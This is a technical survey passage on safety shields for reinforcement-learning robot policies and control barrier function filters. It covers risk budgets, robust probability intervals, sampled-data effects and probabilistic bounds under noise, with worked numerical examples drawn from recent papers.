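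These shields check the policy's probability distribution over actions as well as the action it samples. With a threshold of 15%, a policy that makes the 50/50 choice and then takes the second detour is safe because its risk is 14.5%, while a policy that always takes the first shortcut is unsafe because its risk is at least 19%. Either policy can propose the first shortcut, so the shield needs the policy's probabilities to determine whether to allow it.

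If the policy uses diffusion or flow matching, the shield receives only the drawn action, which it can treat as if the policy had chosen it with certainty. If the shield guarantees the threshold for every policy, the guarantee still holds, because the software could have made all its random draws before the run. Each set of draws would give a deterministic policy whose risk the shield keeps below $\nu$, so their average risk is also below $\nu$. But with a threshold of 15%, such a shield would have to block the first shortcut every time.

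### Adding permissions one at a time

A pessimistic shield for the lift example allows the robot only to wait on both floors. A shield could safely permit more, such as "go" on floor A but not on floor B, for a total risk of 50%. Alternatively, it could allow "go" with probability at most 30% on floor A and at most 70% on floor B. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated, meaning that they are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any additional policy. Most models have many saturated shields, so someone has to decide where the robot may take risks.

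The general proof that saturated shields exist doesn't show how to compute one. The paper therefore builds shields step by step, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. The method goes through a log of choices the policy has made and, for each one, computes the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice. It permits the choice if this risk is at most $\nu$ and otherwise keeps it blocked. The final shield depends on the order of the log, since permissions for useless actions can use up the allowed risk before useful ones come up.

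An offline shield uses a log from earlier runs. An online shield starts without one and extends itself after each run, so it blocks a risky choice the first time it occurs and may allow it from the next run onwards. It must not add permissions during a run. Otherwise, whether the robot arrived on floor A or floor B, it would be safe to allow "go" on that floor given the shield's existing permissions, and the shield would permit it at once. Each decision would be correct when made, but the robot would collide in every run.

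The team compared the shields on a small slippery corridor, two grids with a delivery drone, and a power-management task in which a device serves as many requests as it can before its battery runs out. The lowest possible risk in each is zero, so an ordinary δ-shield blocks every risky choice for any value of δ. The team therefore also tested an additive δ-shield, which limits the increase in risk instead of the ratio. The table shows results for greedy policies, which pursue rewards and ignore safety. Each pair gives the risk of a run and the share of actions that the shield allowed.

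| Task and threshold | No shield | No-risk shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 1.0%, 79% |
| Power management, 20% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% |
| Small drone grid, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Large drone grid, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% |

In the power-management task, the additive δ-shield had no effect, while the online shield kept the risk to about 1% and still allowed slightly more actions than a shield that tolerates no risk. In the small drone grid, the share of allowed actions more than doubled when the shield tolerated a risk of up to 20%. The large grid is an exception, because the additive δ-shield happened to stay within the threshold there and allowed more actions than the online shield, but nobody could have relied on this without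 calculating the risk for that policy.

The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the no-risk shield, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the additive δ-shield. The online shield processed at least 700 decisions a second, which is fast enough for a robot that chooses 20 or 50 actions a second. In most cases, a shield built from logged choices came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 choices.

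### Including a risk budget in the action

The impossibility theorem applies to shields that receive only the history and the current choice. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier approach in which the policy must also give the shield a risk budget for every state the action could lead to. The shield accepts the action if the average of these budgets is no higher than the current budget and each budget is at least as high as the lowest risk achievable in that state. The second condition ensures that the robot can always stay within its budget.

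In the lift example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5. A policy that goes on floor A can assign a budget of 1 to that floor and 0 to floor B, because the average is 0.5. If the lift then stops at floor B, the robot has to wait. A policy that goes on both floors would need a budget of 1 for each, and the shield rejects this before the lift moves. Every policy that keeps to its budgets is safe, and every safe policy can be expressed with suitable budgets. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the shield now has information about both floors.

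The drawback is that the policy has to learn many more outputs. Existing robot policies don't produce risk budgets, so engineers would have to retrain them or add a component that does.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler scheme, with a fixed risk budget for each time step. It trains a task policy to earn rewards and a backup policy to avoid harm. At step $t$, the shield calculates the risk of taking the proposed action once and following the backup policy afterwards. If this risk is below the step's budget, $\varepsilon_t$, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The step budgets must add up to no more than the total budget, $\varepsilon$.

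For a run of $T$ steps, each step can receive $\varepsilon/T$. If the run has no fixed end, the budgets have to shrink over time. The paper suggests

$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{6\,\varepsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}$$

which gives 61% of the total to the first step and only 0.006% to the hundredth. The shield therefore becomes very strict as time goes on. To make it less so, the implementation tracks how much risk the robot has actually taken and carries the unused part forward.

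According to the paper's theorem, the total risk stays below $\varepsilon$ even if the backup policy has an initial risk of up to $\varepsilon$. This claim appears to be too strong. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 10%, with a budget of 5% for each of two steps. At the first step every action has a risk of at least 9%, so the shield uses the backup policy, which has a risk of 9%. If the robot survives, waiting would carry no risk, but the task policy proposes an action with a risk of 4.9%, and the shield allows it because it is within the step's budget. The total risk is $0.09 + 0.91 \times 0.049 \approx 13.5\%$. The total risk is, however, limited to the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the step budgets, which is 19% here. If the backup policy has no initial risk, this limit is the same as the theorem's.

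Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier method that assigns budgets to next states, in four small simulated tasks. RECREG earned higher rewards in all four because its simpler actions made learning easier. Both methods met their safety targets within statistical error. In one task RECREG was safe in 95.1% of runs against a target of 96%, and in another ProbShield was safe in 98.5% against a target of 99%.

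### When the probabilities are unknown

All these calculations use exact transition probabilities, which engineers rarely have but can estimate from data. If a robot takes a wet corner 1,000 times and slips 20 times, the obvious estimate of the slip rate is 2%. But after ten passes without a slip, the same method gives zero, and a shield based on that estimate would treat the corner as perfectly safe. Those ten passes are compatible with a slip rate of up to about 31%.

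Robust shields replace each estimate with an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. A simple formula, known as Hoeffding's inequality, gives an interval that extends on either side of the estimate by

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/c)}{2N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of trials and $c$ is the accepted probability of error. With 1,000 trials and $c = 5\%$, $\eta$ is 4.3 percentage points, so the slip rate may be anywhere from 0 to 6.3%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is much narrower here, from about 1.2% to 3.1%. If every slip ends in a collision and the threshold is 5%, the first interval forces the shield to block the corner and the second doesn't.

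All the intervals in the model have to be correct at once. With 1,000 transitions and an overall error probability of 5%, each interval can have at most a 0.005% chance of being wrong. This widens the Hoeffding interval from 4.3 to 7.3 percentage points.

The shield then calculates as if an opponent could choose the most harmful probabilities within the intervals:

$$V(s) = \min_a \; \max_{P \,\in\, \text{intervals}} \; \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V(s')$$

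If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the real risk can't be higher than the calculated risk. The guarantee therefore includes a confidence level as well as a limit on risk. For example, the data might support 95% confidence that the probability of harm is at most $\nu$.

Data alone can't prove that a transition never happens, so the methods need prior knowledge, either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that exists. If the minimum probability is known, enough trials can rule out a transition that nobody has observed.

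Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined such intervals with risk budgets and tested them on variants of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. They collected between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. Their robust shields met the safety targets in these tests. A shield based on simple estimates tended to yield high rewards but often missed the targets when the number of samples was small or moderate. With very little data, the robust method sometimes couldn't produce a shield because no policy was safe enough in the worst case. As the data grew, its rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

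The samples came from a simulator. Suppose a real robot had 2,000 states and four actions, and each trial took 0.1 seconds. Collecting 20,000 samples of each state-action pair would take 185 days without a break, even if the robot could start every trial in the right state immediately. The robot would also have to try the dangerous actions. A simulator avoids these problems, but the intervals then apply only to the simulator.

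In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build intervals from existing data, such as records of an older policy at work. Their shield allows an action if, in the worst case within those intervals, the robot can still keep its risk below a limit $\theta$ from that point on. With high probability, every action the shield allows also meets this condition in the real process. To keep the computation manageable, the shield ignores risks the robot has already taken, so with $\theta = 20\%$ it would allow both shortcuts in the three-stage delivery.

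The team repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks, the largest a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states. The shield helped most when there were few records, because learning algorithms are then most likely to overestimate the value of a dangerous action. In Pac-Man, for every amount of data tested, the average of the worst 1% of results with the shield was better than the average of all results without it.

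### Updating the shield during training

A robot can also learn the probabilities while it learns its task. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start with a model that lists the possible transitions but not their probabilities. During training they count the outcomes of each action, and every 1,000 episodes they recompute the probability intervals and the shield.

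At first the intervals are so wide that a robust shield would block almost every action. It can't distinguish actions known to be risky from actions the robot has hardly tried, and if it blocks both, the robot never collects the data that would show some of them to be safe. An optimistic shield avoids this by using the best case in each interval. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

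Even with a robust shield, the team had to let the robot explore beyond what the shield allowed. At each step, the robot had a 5% chance of taking an unchecked random action. Over an episode of 100 steps, the chance of at least one such action is 99.4%. The method reduces accidents during training but therefore can't guarantee a limit on them.

The robust version didn't always produce the safer policy. In a task where one aircraft has to avoid another, the robot found an imperfect route early on. The data soon showed that this route was moderately safe, while the intervals for other routes remained wide. The shield therefore kept the robot on the first route, even though better ones might have existed. After training, 8.3% of this policy's episodes were unsafe, although the shield's limit was 5%. For most decisions, no action met the limit, so the shield could only allow the actions closest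 in risk to the safest one.

The experiments also show that a shield can fail to prevent harm when it doesn't look far enough ahead. In one task, the robot chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other offers a higher reward but exposes the robot to danger at every step. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the robot take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 0% at a horizon of 100 steps. In another task, the robot collects rewards near a gravity well. Extending the horizon from 6 to 100 steps reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 4.0% but cut the average reward from 24.6 to 8.3.

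RECREG can learn its model during training as well. Its guarantee then depends on how often the robot has tried each action in each state. The required number of visits is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \, \ln\frac{|A|\,|S|}{c}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, $\varepsilon'$ the tolerated error in the risk, $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions, and $c$ the probability that the guarantee fails. For 100 states, four actions, ten steps, an error of 1% and $c = 5\%$, this comes to about 900 million visits to each combination, before multiplying by a constant. Formulas of this kind are usually far more cautious than practice requires, but a robot clearly can't satisfy this one by trial and error.

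### Shields without a model

Model-free methods train a network, called a critic, to estimate the risk of each action without using transition probabilities. In RECREG's model-free version, the shield compares the critic's estimate with the step budget. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the number of states is finite and the robot keeps visiting all of them. The proof does not cover safety before the estimates have converged. They also tested a version with learned image-based models on the video game Seaquest. It rarely broke the rules and scored higher than the other methods they tried, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

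Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, combine a critic with a risk budget, for continuous actions as well as discrete ones. Their budget limits the expected total cost of a run, where the engineers define the cost of each unwanted event. When the policy's distribution over actions is too expensive, the shield mixes it with the action that the critic rates as safest. Suppose the budget is 5, the proposed distribution has an expected cost of 8 and the safest action has a cost of 2. Leaving aside the discount on later costs, the weight of the safest action has to be

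$$\lambda = \frac{8 - 5}{8 - 2} = 0.5$$

so the robot takes the safest action half of the time, and the expected cost is $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$. A single run can still cost much more than 5. If the only cost is 1 for a collision that ends the run, the expected cost without discounting is the same as the probability of a collision.

The guarantee allows for errors in the critic. If its estimates are wrong by at most $\Delta$, and the method discounts later costs by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the expected cost exceeds the budget by at most

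$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 allows an excess of 20, while the cost limits in the paper's experiments were 5 and 10. The engineers also can't measure $\Delta$ directly, because they would need to know the true costs that the critic is supposed to estimate.

In practice the method did better than this bound suggests. The tests used three random seeds on six simulated tasks, including running robots with a speed limit and small vehicles that had to stay inside a boundary or avoid hazards. The method stayed within the cost limit throughout training in the running tasks, and after a few steps in the boundary tasks. In the hazard tasks its average cost was also below the limit, apart from occasional small violations, but it earned less reward than some methods that exceeded the limit more often. The paper's proof that the shield doesn't rule out the best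 safe policy applies only to deterministic worlds, where each action has one possible outcome.

### From grid worlds to robots

According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), Tempest was until recently the only available tool that computed shields for probabilistic models, and users had to write their own code to transfer its results into their training software. The paper introduces TempestPy, a library that connects Tempest to Gymnasium, the standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. The user provides a model, a rule and a threshold, for example that the risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps must not exceed 5%. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and can place the shield before or after the policy. If no action is below the threshold, the shield falls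 back on the least risky ones.

This again tests each action separately, assuming that the robot will be careful afterwards. The threshold therefore limits the risk of each decision, but the risk of a whole run can be higher, as in the three-stage delivery.

The user also has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. In a grid world this is easy, because the observation contains the robot's coordinates. For a robot with cameras, the function would have to include the entire perception system. Pranger and Könighofer generate the models for their own grid worlds automatically, but the user has to write the model for any other environment, which they say can take considerable effort and expertise.

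None of these experiments used a physical robot. Those that guaranteed a limit on the risk of a whole run used models with few states, 87,000 in the largest case that Heck and colleagues tested. A robot arm with seven joints would have 1.28 billion configurations even if engineers divided each joint's range into just 20 positions, without counting the arm's speed or anything around it. The forklift experiment suggests a more realistic use. Its shield only chose which aisle to enter next at each crossing, and other software handled the steering and braking in between.

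## Control barrier functions

Steering and braking commands are continuous, and a shield can handle them only by rounding them to a finite list. A safety filter works on the commands directly. One of the most widely used types relies on a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from leaving the states it should stay in. The filter limits how fast the function's value may fall.

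### Slowing down before the boundary

A barrier function $h$ assigns a number to every state $x$ of the robot. The number is positive inside the set of safe states, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a robot that must not hit an obstacle, $h$ can be the distance to the obstacle.

In the 1940s, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set if and only if $h$ is not falling at any point on the boundary. A filter that enforced only this condition would let the robot approach the obstacle at full speed and then demand an instant stop. Some later methods required that $h$ never fall at all, so a robot ten metres from an obstacle couldn't move any closer to it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set a limit between these extremes:

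$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the boundary $h$ may fall quickly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition. The simplest choice is to multiply $h$ by a constant, also written $\alpha$. In that case $h$ can fall no faster than an exponential decay,

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

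and this never reaches zero.

Suppose software directly commands the speed of a robot that is 0.3 m from an obstacle, and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. The distance may shrink at no more than $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ m/s, so the filter cuts a proposed speed of 1.0 m/s to 0.6 m/s. If the policy keeps proposing 1.0 m/s, the robot is 4 cm from the obstacle and moving at 8 cm/s one second later, and it keeps getting closer without ever reaching the obstacle.

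The value of $\alpha$ determines how early the filter intervenes. For a robot travelling towards the boundary at 1.0 m/s, the filter starts to slow it 0.5 m from the boundary if $\alpha$ is 2, and 0.1 m from the boundary if $\alpha$ is 10. The condition also makes the robot move back towards safety if it ends up past the boundary. Suppose the robot must stay 0.3 m from people and someone steps to within 0.25 m. Then $h$ is −0.05 m and, if $\alpha$ is 2, must rise by at least 0.1 m/s, so the robot backs away.

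The overview *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) adds that the condition is no stricter than necessary. If any controller can keep the robot inside a closed and bounded set with a smooth boundary, then $h$ satisfies the condition for some $\alpha$.

### The closest safe command

The filter should change the proposed command $u_{\text{prop}}$ as little as possible. For many robots, the state changes according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ describes what happens without a command and $g$ the effect of the command $u$. The filter then solves

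$$\min_u \ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left side of the constraint is $\dot h$, written out using the barrier's slope $\nabla h$. Because $u$ appears in the constraint only to the first power, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. According to the 2016 paper, controllers of this form have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on model cars.

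With a single constraint and no limits on the motors, the solution can be written as a formula. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives this formula for moving obstacles. If the proposed command meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the filter adds the smallest sufficient correction, in the direction that raises $h$ fastest. For example, if the policy proposes moving towards a wall 0.3 m away at 1.0 m/s and along it at 0.5 m/s, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.6 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

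Engineers have placed barrier filters such as AEGIS behind VLA models, and others have learned barrier functions from camera images.

### Between two updates

*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out that the proof relies on a command that changes continuously. A computer holds each command until the next update. At 20 updates a second, the robot in the example travels 3 cm at 0.6 m/s before the filter can correct it, which is harmless. But if $\alpha$ is 30 per second, the filter permits $30 \times 0.3 = 9$ m/s. A robot that could move this fast would travel 45 cm between updates, so it would hit the obstacle before the filter could correct it, even though its command satisfied the condition when the filter computed it.

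In general, a robot that uses the full allowance multiplies its distance by $1 - \alpha T$ in each interval of length $T$. At 20 updates a second, $\alpha$ must therefore stay below 20 per second. A discrete-time barrier function builds this into the condition by using the predicted state at the next update:

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge q\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 \le q \le 1$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $T = 0.05$ seconds, $q$ is 0.9. The drawback is that the constraint may no longer be linear in the command, which can make the optimisation much harder.

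*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that discrete-time designs guarantee safety only at the moments of the updates. A small robot that moves at 2 m/s and updates every 50 ms covers 10 cm between updates, so it could be 3 cm in front of a 4 cm thick pole at one update and 3 cm behind it at the next, having hit the pole in between. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) extends the guarantee to the time between updates by adding a small buffer to the condition, large enough to cover whatever can happen in that time. At 1 m/s, for instance, the robot covers 5 cm per interval, so if it is more than 2.5 cm from every obstacle at both ends of the interval, it can't have touched one in between.

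### What the motors can deliver

A function $h$ is a valid control barrier function only if, in every state in the safe set, some command within the motors' limits satisfies the condition. The robot with a commanded speed can always satisfy it near a stationary obstacle by stopping. But if a person walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s and the robot can reverse at only 0.3 m/s, then with $\alpha = 2$ no available command satisfies the condition once the person is less than 0.1 m away. Choosing another barrier doesn't help, because a person who keeps walking will eventually reach the robot. The engineers have to make an assumption about the person, such as that they will stop.

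Most robots can't change their speed instantly, so the command acts on acceleration. If $h$ is the distance $d$ and the robot's speed is $v$, then $\dot h = -v$. This doesn't contain the acceleration $a$, so the filter can't affect whether the condition holds.

The standard remedy, known as an exponential or high-order barrier function, applies the condition twice. The first application requires $v \le c_1 d$. The filter then treats the margin $c_1 d - v$ as a new barrier, whose rate of change does contain the acceleration. This gives

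$$a \le c_2\,(c_1 d - v) - c_1 v$$

With $c_1 = c_2 = 2$ per second, the limit is $4d - 4v$. A robot moving at 1 m/s, 0.6 m from the obstacle, must brake at 1.6 m/s² or more. The robot must also start in a state that satisfies the first condition, which at 1 m/s means at least 0.5 m away.

Ames and colleagues used this method in simulation to make a two-legged robot walk across stepping stones. The foot has to land on the stone at the end of a step, but a barrier applies at every moment. They therefore required the moving foot to stay inside one circle and outside another throughout the step. They chose the circles so that any path between them ends on the stone.

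Applying the condition twice doesn't guarantee that the brakes are strong enough. In the example, the hardest braking the filter can require at speed $v$ is $2v$. Brakes that deliver 2 m/s² are strong enough up to 1 m/s, but at 2 m/s the filter may require 4 m/s². The 2016 paper called the design of barriers for such systems with limited motors an open question.

One answer in the 2019 overview is to build the barrier from an evading manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. The value of $h$ in a state is the smallest distance to the obstacle that the robot would reach if it began the manoeuvre there. For braking at 2 m/s², this is

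$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{4}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a \le -2 + \frac{2\alpha h}{v}$$

On the boundary, the filter requires 2 m/s² of braking, which is the most the brakes can deliver. At 0.6 m and 1 m/s, with $\alpha = 2$, it requires 0.6 m/s² instead of 1.6 m/s². The braking manoeuvre always satisfies the condition, so a safe command is always available.

Hess and colleagues compare a barrier of this kind with a filter that switches to full braking at the last possible moment. Their vehicle approaches an obstacle at 6 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The switching filter brakes at full force from a distance of 3.6 m. The barrier filter, with $\alpha = 2$, starts braking gently at 6.6 m. This makes the ride smoother, but it also overrides the policy earlier than necessary.

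For more complicated robots, the smallest distance during a manoeuvre rarely has a formula. Simulation is possible, but the filter also needs the slope of $h$ in every direction, which takes more computation as the number of state variables grows. Sum-of-squares programming searches for a polynomial $h$ automatically by writing the required conditions as sums of squared polynomials, which can't be negative. It typically needs polynomial equations of motion. Hess and colleagues conclude that there is still no general way to construct barrier functions, and that handcrafted ones usually exclude many safe states.

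Some industrial systems already have a known safe set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) turns such a set directly into a barrier function by measuring how far the set would have to shrink or stretch for its edge to pass through the current state. A single parameter controls how early the filter intervenes. The method applies to convex sets, which have no dents or holes, and its guarantee covers disturbances within known bounds.

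### Constraints that conflict

A robot usually has several barriers at once, and they can conflict even if each is valid on its own. For example, a person 0.1 m away approaches a robot at 0.5 m/s, and there is a wall 0.1 m behind the robot. With $\alpha = 2$, the barrier for the person requires the robot to reverse at 0.3 m/s or faster, but the barrier for the wall limits it to 0.2 m/s. The quadratic program has no solution, but the software still has to send a command.

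A common remedy is to let the program violate a constraint but penalize the violation. In the 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues do this for the robot's task, so the program may fall short of the task's goal but may not break the safety condition. If two safety conditions conflict, at least one of them has to be relaxed as well. If the squared violations are penalized equally and the policy's proposed action is ignored, the robot reverses at 0.25 m/s. If the penalty for violating the person's safety condition is nine times as large, it reverses at 0.29 m/s. Engineers can thus decide in advance which condition takes priority, but the original guarantee no longer holds.

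It is better to find such conflicts before the robot starts work. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) calculate the region of states in which the program has a solution, for robots whose equations of motion are linear and whose limits are flat boundaries, such as walls or speed limits. Their method can certify that the program stays solvable as the robot moves. It also identifies conflicts that no choice of constants like $c_1$ and $c_2$ can remove, so engineers have to change the barriers or the motors. They illustrate the method with a simple accelerating mass and an aircraft.

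### Stuck in front of an obstacle

A filter can also keep the robot safe while preventing it from ever finishing its task. If the target lies directly behind a round pillar and the policy always heads straight for the target, the filter gradually slows the robot to a stop in front of the pillar.

A small sideways push is enough to free the robot, because part of the proposed command then points round the pillar. A policy that samples its actions may provide this push by chance. But in a U-shaped recess, the robot would have to move away from the target to get out, and small pushes aren't enough.

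*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses this problem for controllers that would reach their target from any starting point without a filter. With the filter, the robot can come to rest somewhere else, circle forever or keep moving further away. This happens because the filter uses only the current value and slope of $h$, so it can't compare routes. Tuning $\alpha$ changes where the robot slows down, but it doesn't get the robot out of a recess. The usual remedy is to have a planner choose a way round the obstacle and the filter check the resulting commands.

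### Why noise rules out certainty

If a disturbance has a known limit, the filter can allow for the worst case. For example, if wheel slip can increase the robot's speed by up to 0.1 m/s, the cap at 0.3 m falls from 0.6 to 0.5 m/s. But engineers often model errors with a normal distribution, which has no upper limit.

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a minimal example. At each step, the controller chooses a position, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to it. The position must stay between −1 and 1. Even if the controller always chooses 0, which is the best choice, the position has about a 32% chance of leaving the range at each step.

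Smaller noise only delays the failure. Suppose a robot in a corridor returns to the centre line at every step with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the walls are 50 cm from that line on each side. The chance of hitting a wall is about 0.00006% per step. At 20 steps a second, this adds up to 4% in an hour and 63% in a day.

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) adapted the barrier condition to continuous random noise and made a stronger claim, that the condition keeps the system safe forever with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted this with a particle that moves purely at random along a line and has to stay on the positive side. If $h = x$, where $x$ is the particle's position, the average rate of change of $h$ is zero, so the condition holds wherever $x$ is positive,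 but the particle will still cross zero at some point. The original proof divided time into intervals and treated them one by one, but in this example the intervals never get past the first moment at which the particle reaches a certain level. The 2023 paper lists five later papers that had relied on the theorem.

They also derive a condition that does guarantee safety with probability one. It requires the push away from the boundary to grow without limit as the robot gets closer, which no real motor can provide. The push must also grow fast enough. With constant noise, a push proportional to $1/\sqrt{h}$ is too weak, while one proportional to $1/h$ can suffice if it is strong enough relative to the noise.

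### Bounding the risk over a limited time

One can still bound the probability of leaving the set within $K$ steps. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) traces this approach to work by Harold Kushner in the 1960s. The approach uses supermartingales, random quantities whose expected next value is never higher than their current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example. If the gambler starts with €10 and can't go into debt, the chance of ever reaching €100 is at most 10%, because a higher chance would make the average outcome more than €10. In general, a supermartingale that starts at $W_0$ and never becomes negative rises above a level $\lambda$ with probability at most $W_0/\lambda$, a result called Ville's inequality.

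To apply this to a robot, the filter enforces the discrete-time barrier condition on average, so that the expected value of $h(x_{k+1})$ is at least $q\,h(x_k)$. If $h$ is never larger than $B$, then

$$W_k = B - q^{K-k}\,h(x_k)$$

is a supermartingale that doesn't become negative. It exceeds $B$ as soon as $h$ is negative, which means that the robot has left the set. Ville's inequality therefore gives

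$$\Pr(\text{the robot leaves within } K \text{ steps}) \le \frac{W_0}{B} = 1 - q^K\,\frac{h(x_0)}{B}$$

For a robot that starts where $h$ is largest, with $q = 0.9$, the bound over 20 steps (one second) is 88%, which is of little use. If the filter can achieve $q = 0.995$, the bound is 9.5% over one second but 99.8% over a minute. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) derives related bounds from a condition that lets the expected value fall by a fixed amount per step.

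The true risk is often much lower than the bound. In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) compared the bound with hundreds of simulated runs and found it quite conservative. They also showed that an ordinary filter can fail to enforce its condition, because it computes $h$ at the average next state instead of the average of $h$. For example, on a path 1 m wide, $h = 0.25 - y^2$ for a robot $y$ metres from the centre. If the robot's next position averages $y = 0$ with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the ordinary filter computes $h = 0.25$, but the average of $h$ is only 0.24. Their filter subtracts an allowance for this difference.

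They tested the new filter on a simulated four-legged robot walking 7 m along such a path, and estimated the noise from 15 minutes of walking. In 50 runs with each controller, the new filter didn't prevent every violation, but it had the fewest and smallest. The robot without a filter had the largest violations.

The 2024 paper obtains a tighter bound from Freedman's inequality, which also takes into account how much $h$ varies. Let $m$ be the largest unexpected drop in $h$ in one step and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of $h$ per step. If $h$ doesn't fall on average, the bound is

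$$\left(\frac{\xi^2}{\lambda + \xi^2}\right)^{\lambda + \xi^2} e^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{h(x_0)}{m}, \quad \xi^2 = \frac{K\sigma^2}{m^2}$$

Suppose a robot starts 0.5 m from a wall, with $B = 1$ m, $m = 0.1$ m and $\sigma = 1$ cm. Ville's inequality bounds the probability that it hits the wall within 100 steps at 50%, while Freedman's inequality bounds it at 0.3%. If $\sigma$ is 3 cm, Freedman's bound rises to 31%.

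In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), Mestres, Werner and colleagues instead limit the risk of each step. Their filter chooses a command for which the barrier condition holds with probability at least $1-p$, so the robot stays in the set for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-p)^H$. This bound doesn't require the outcomes of different steps to be independent, because the limit applies in every state the robot may have reached. They tested the approach in simulation and on a real four-legged robot.

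The margin this requires depends heavily on what the engineers know about the noise. The earlier limit of 0.00000014 per step keeps the risk for an hour to 1%. To meet it when $h$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the average of $h$ has to be about 5 cm above the minimum. If the engineers know only the average and the standard deviation, the paper's condition multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and the margin becomes 27 m. Recorded disturbances can replace assumptions about the distribution, but for such a small $p$ the ranking rule from conformal prediction would need at least 7 million of them, or about 100 hours of data at 20 measurements a second.

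## Reachable sets and guaranteed stopping manoeuvres

A safety layer can predict a braking manoeuvre step by step and check whether it is safe, instead of turning the manoeuvre into a barrier function. The robot may then follow its policy as long as a safe manoeuvre remains available.

In the Simplex architecture, a decision module lets an untrusted controller, such as a learned policy, drive the robot and switches to a trusted one just before it would be too late to prevent harm. Engineers only have to prove that the trusted controller and the decision module are correct. Aerospace engineers call this run-time assurance. The untrusted controller can also be a human pilot. In May 2016, an automatic system of this kind pulled an F-16 fighter jet out of a dive after the pilot lost consciousness.

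### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

For a robot arm near people, the trusted controller usually brakes to a stop. Thumm and Althoff (2022) used this fallback in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* to protect people during and after training. Their safety layer predicts a motion with one short step towards the policy's goal, followed by a complete stop. It then checks whether the arm could hit anyone at any point in that motion.

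The guarantee follows from showing by induction that the robot has a verified stop at the start of every step. A verified stop is a sequence of commands that brings the robot to rest without breaking the rule, whatever the surroundings do within the limits of the model.

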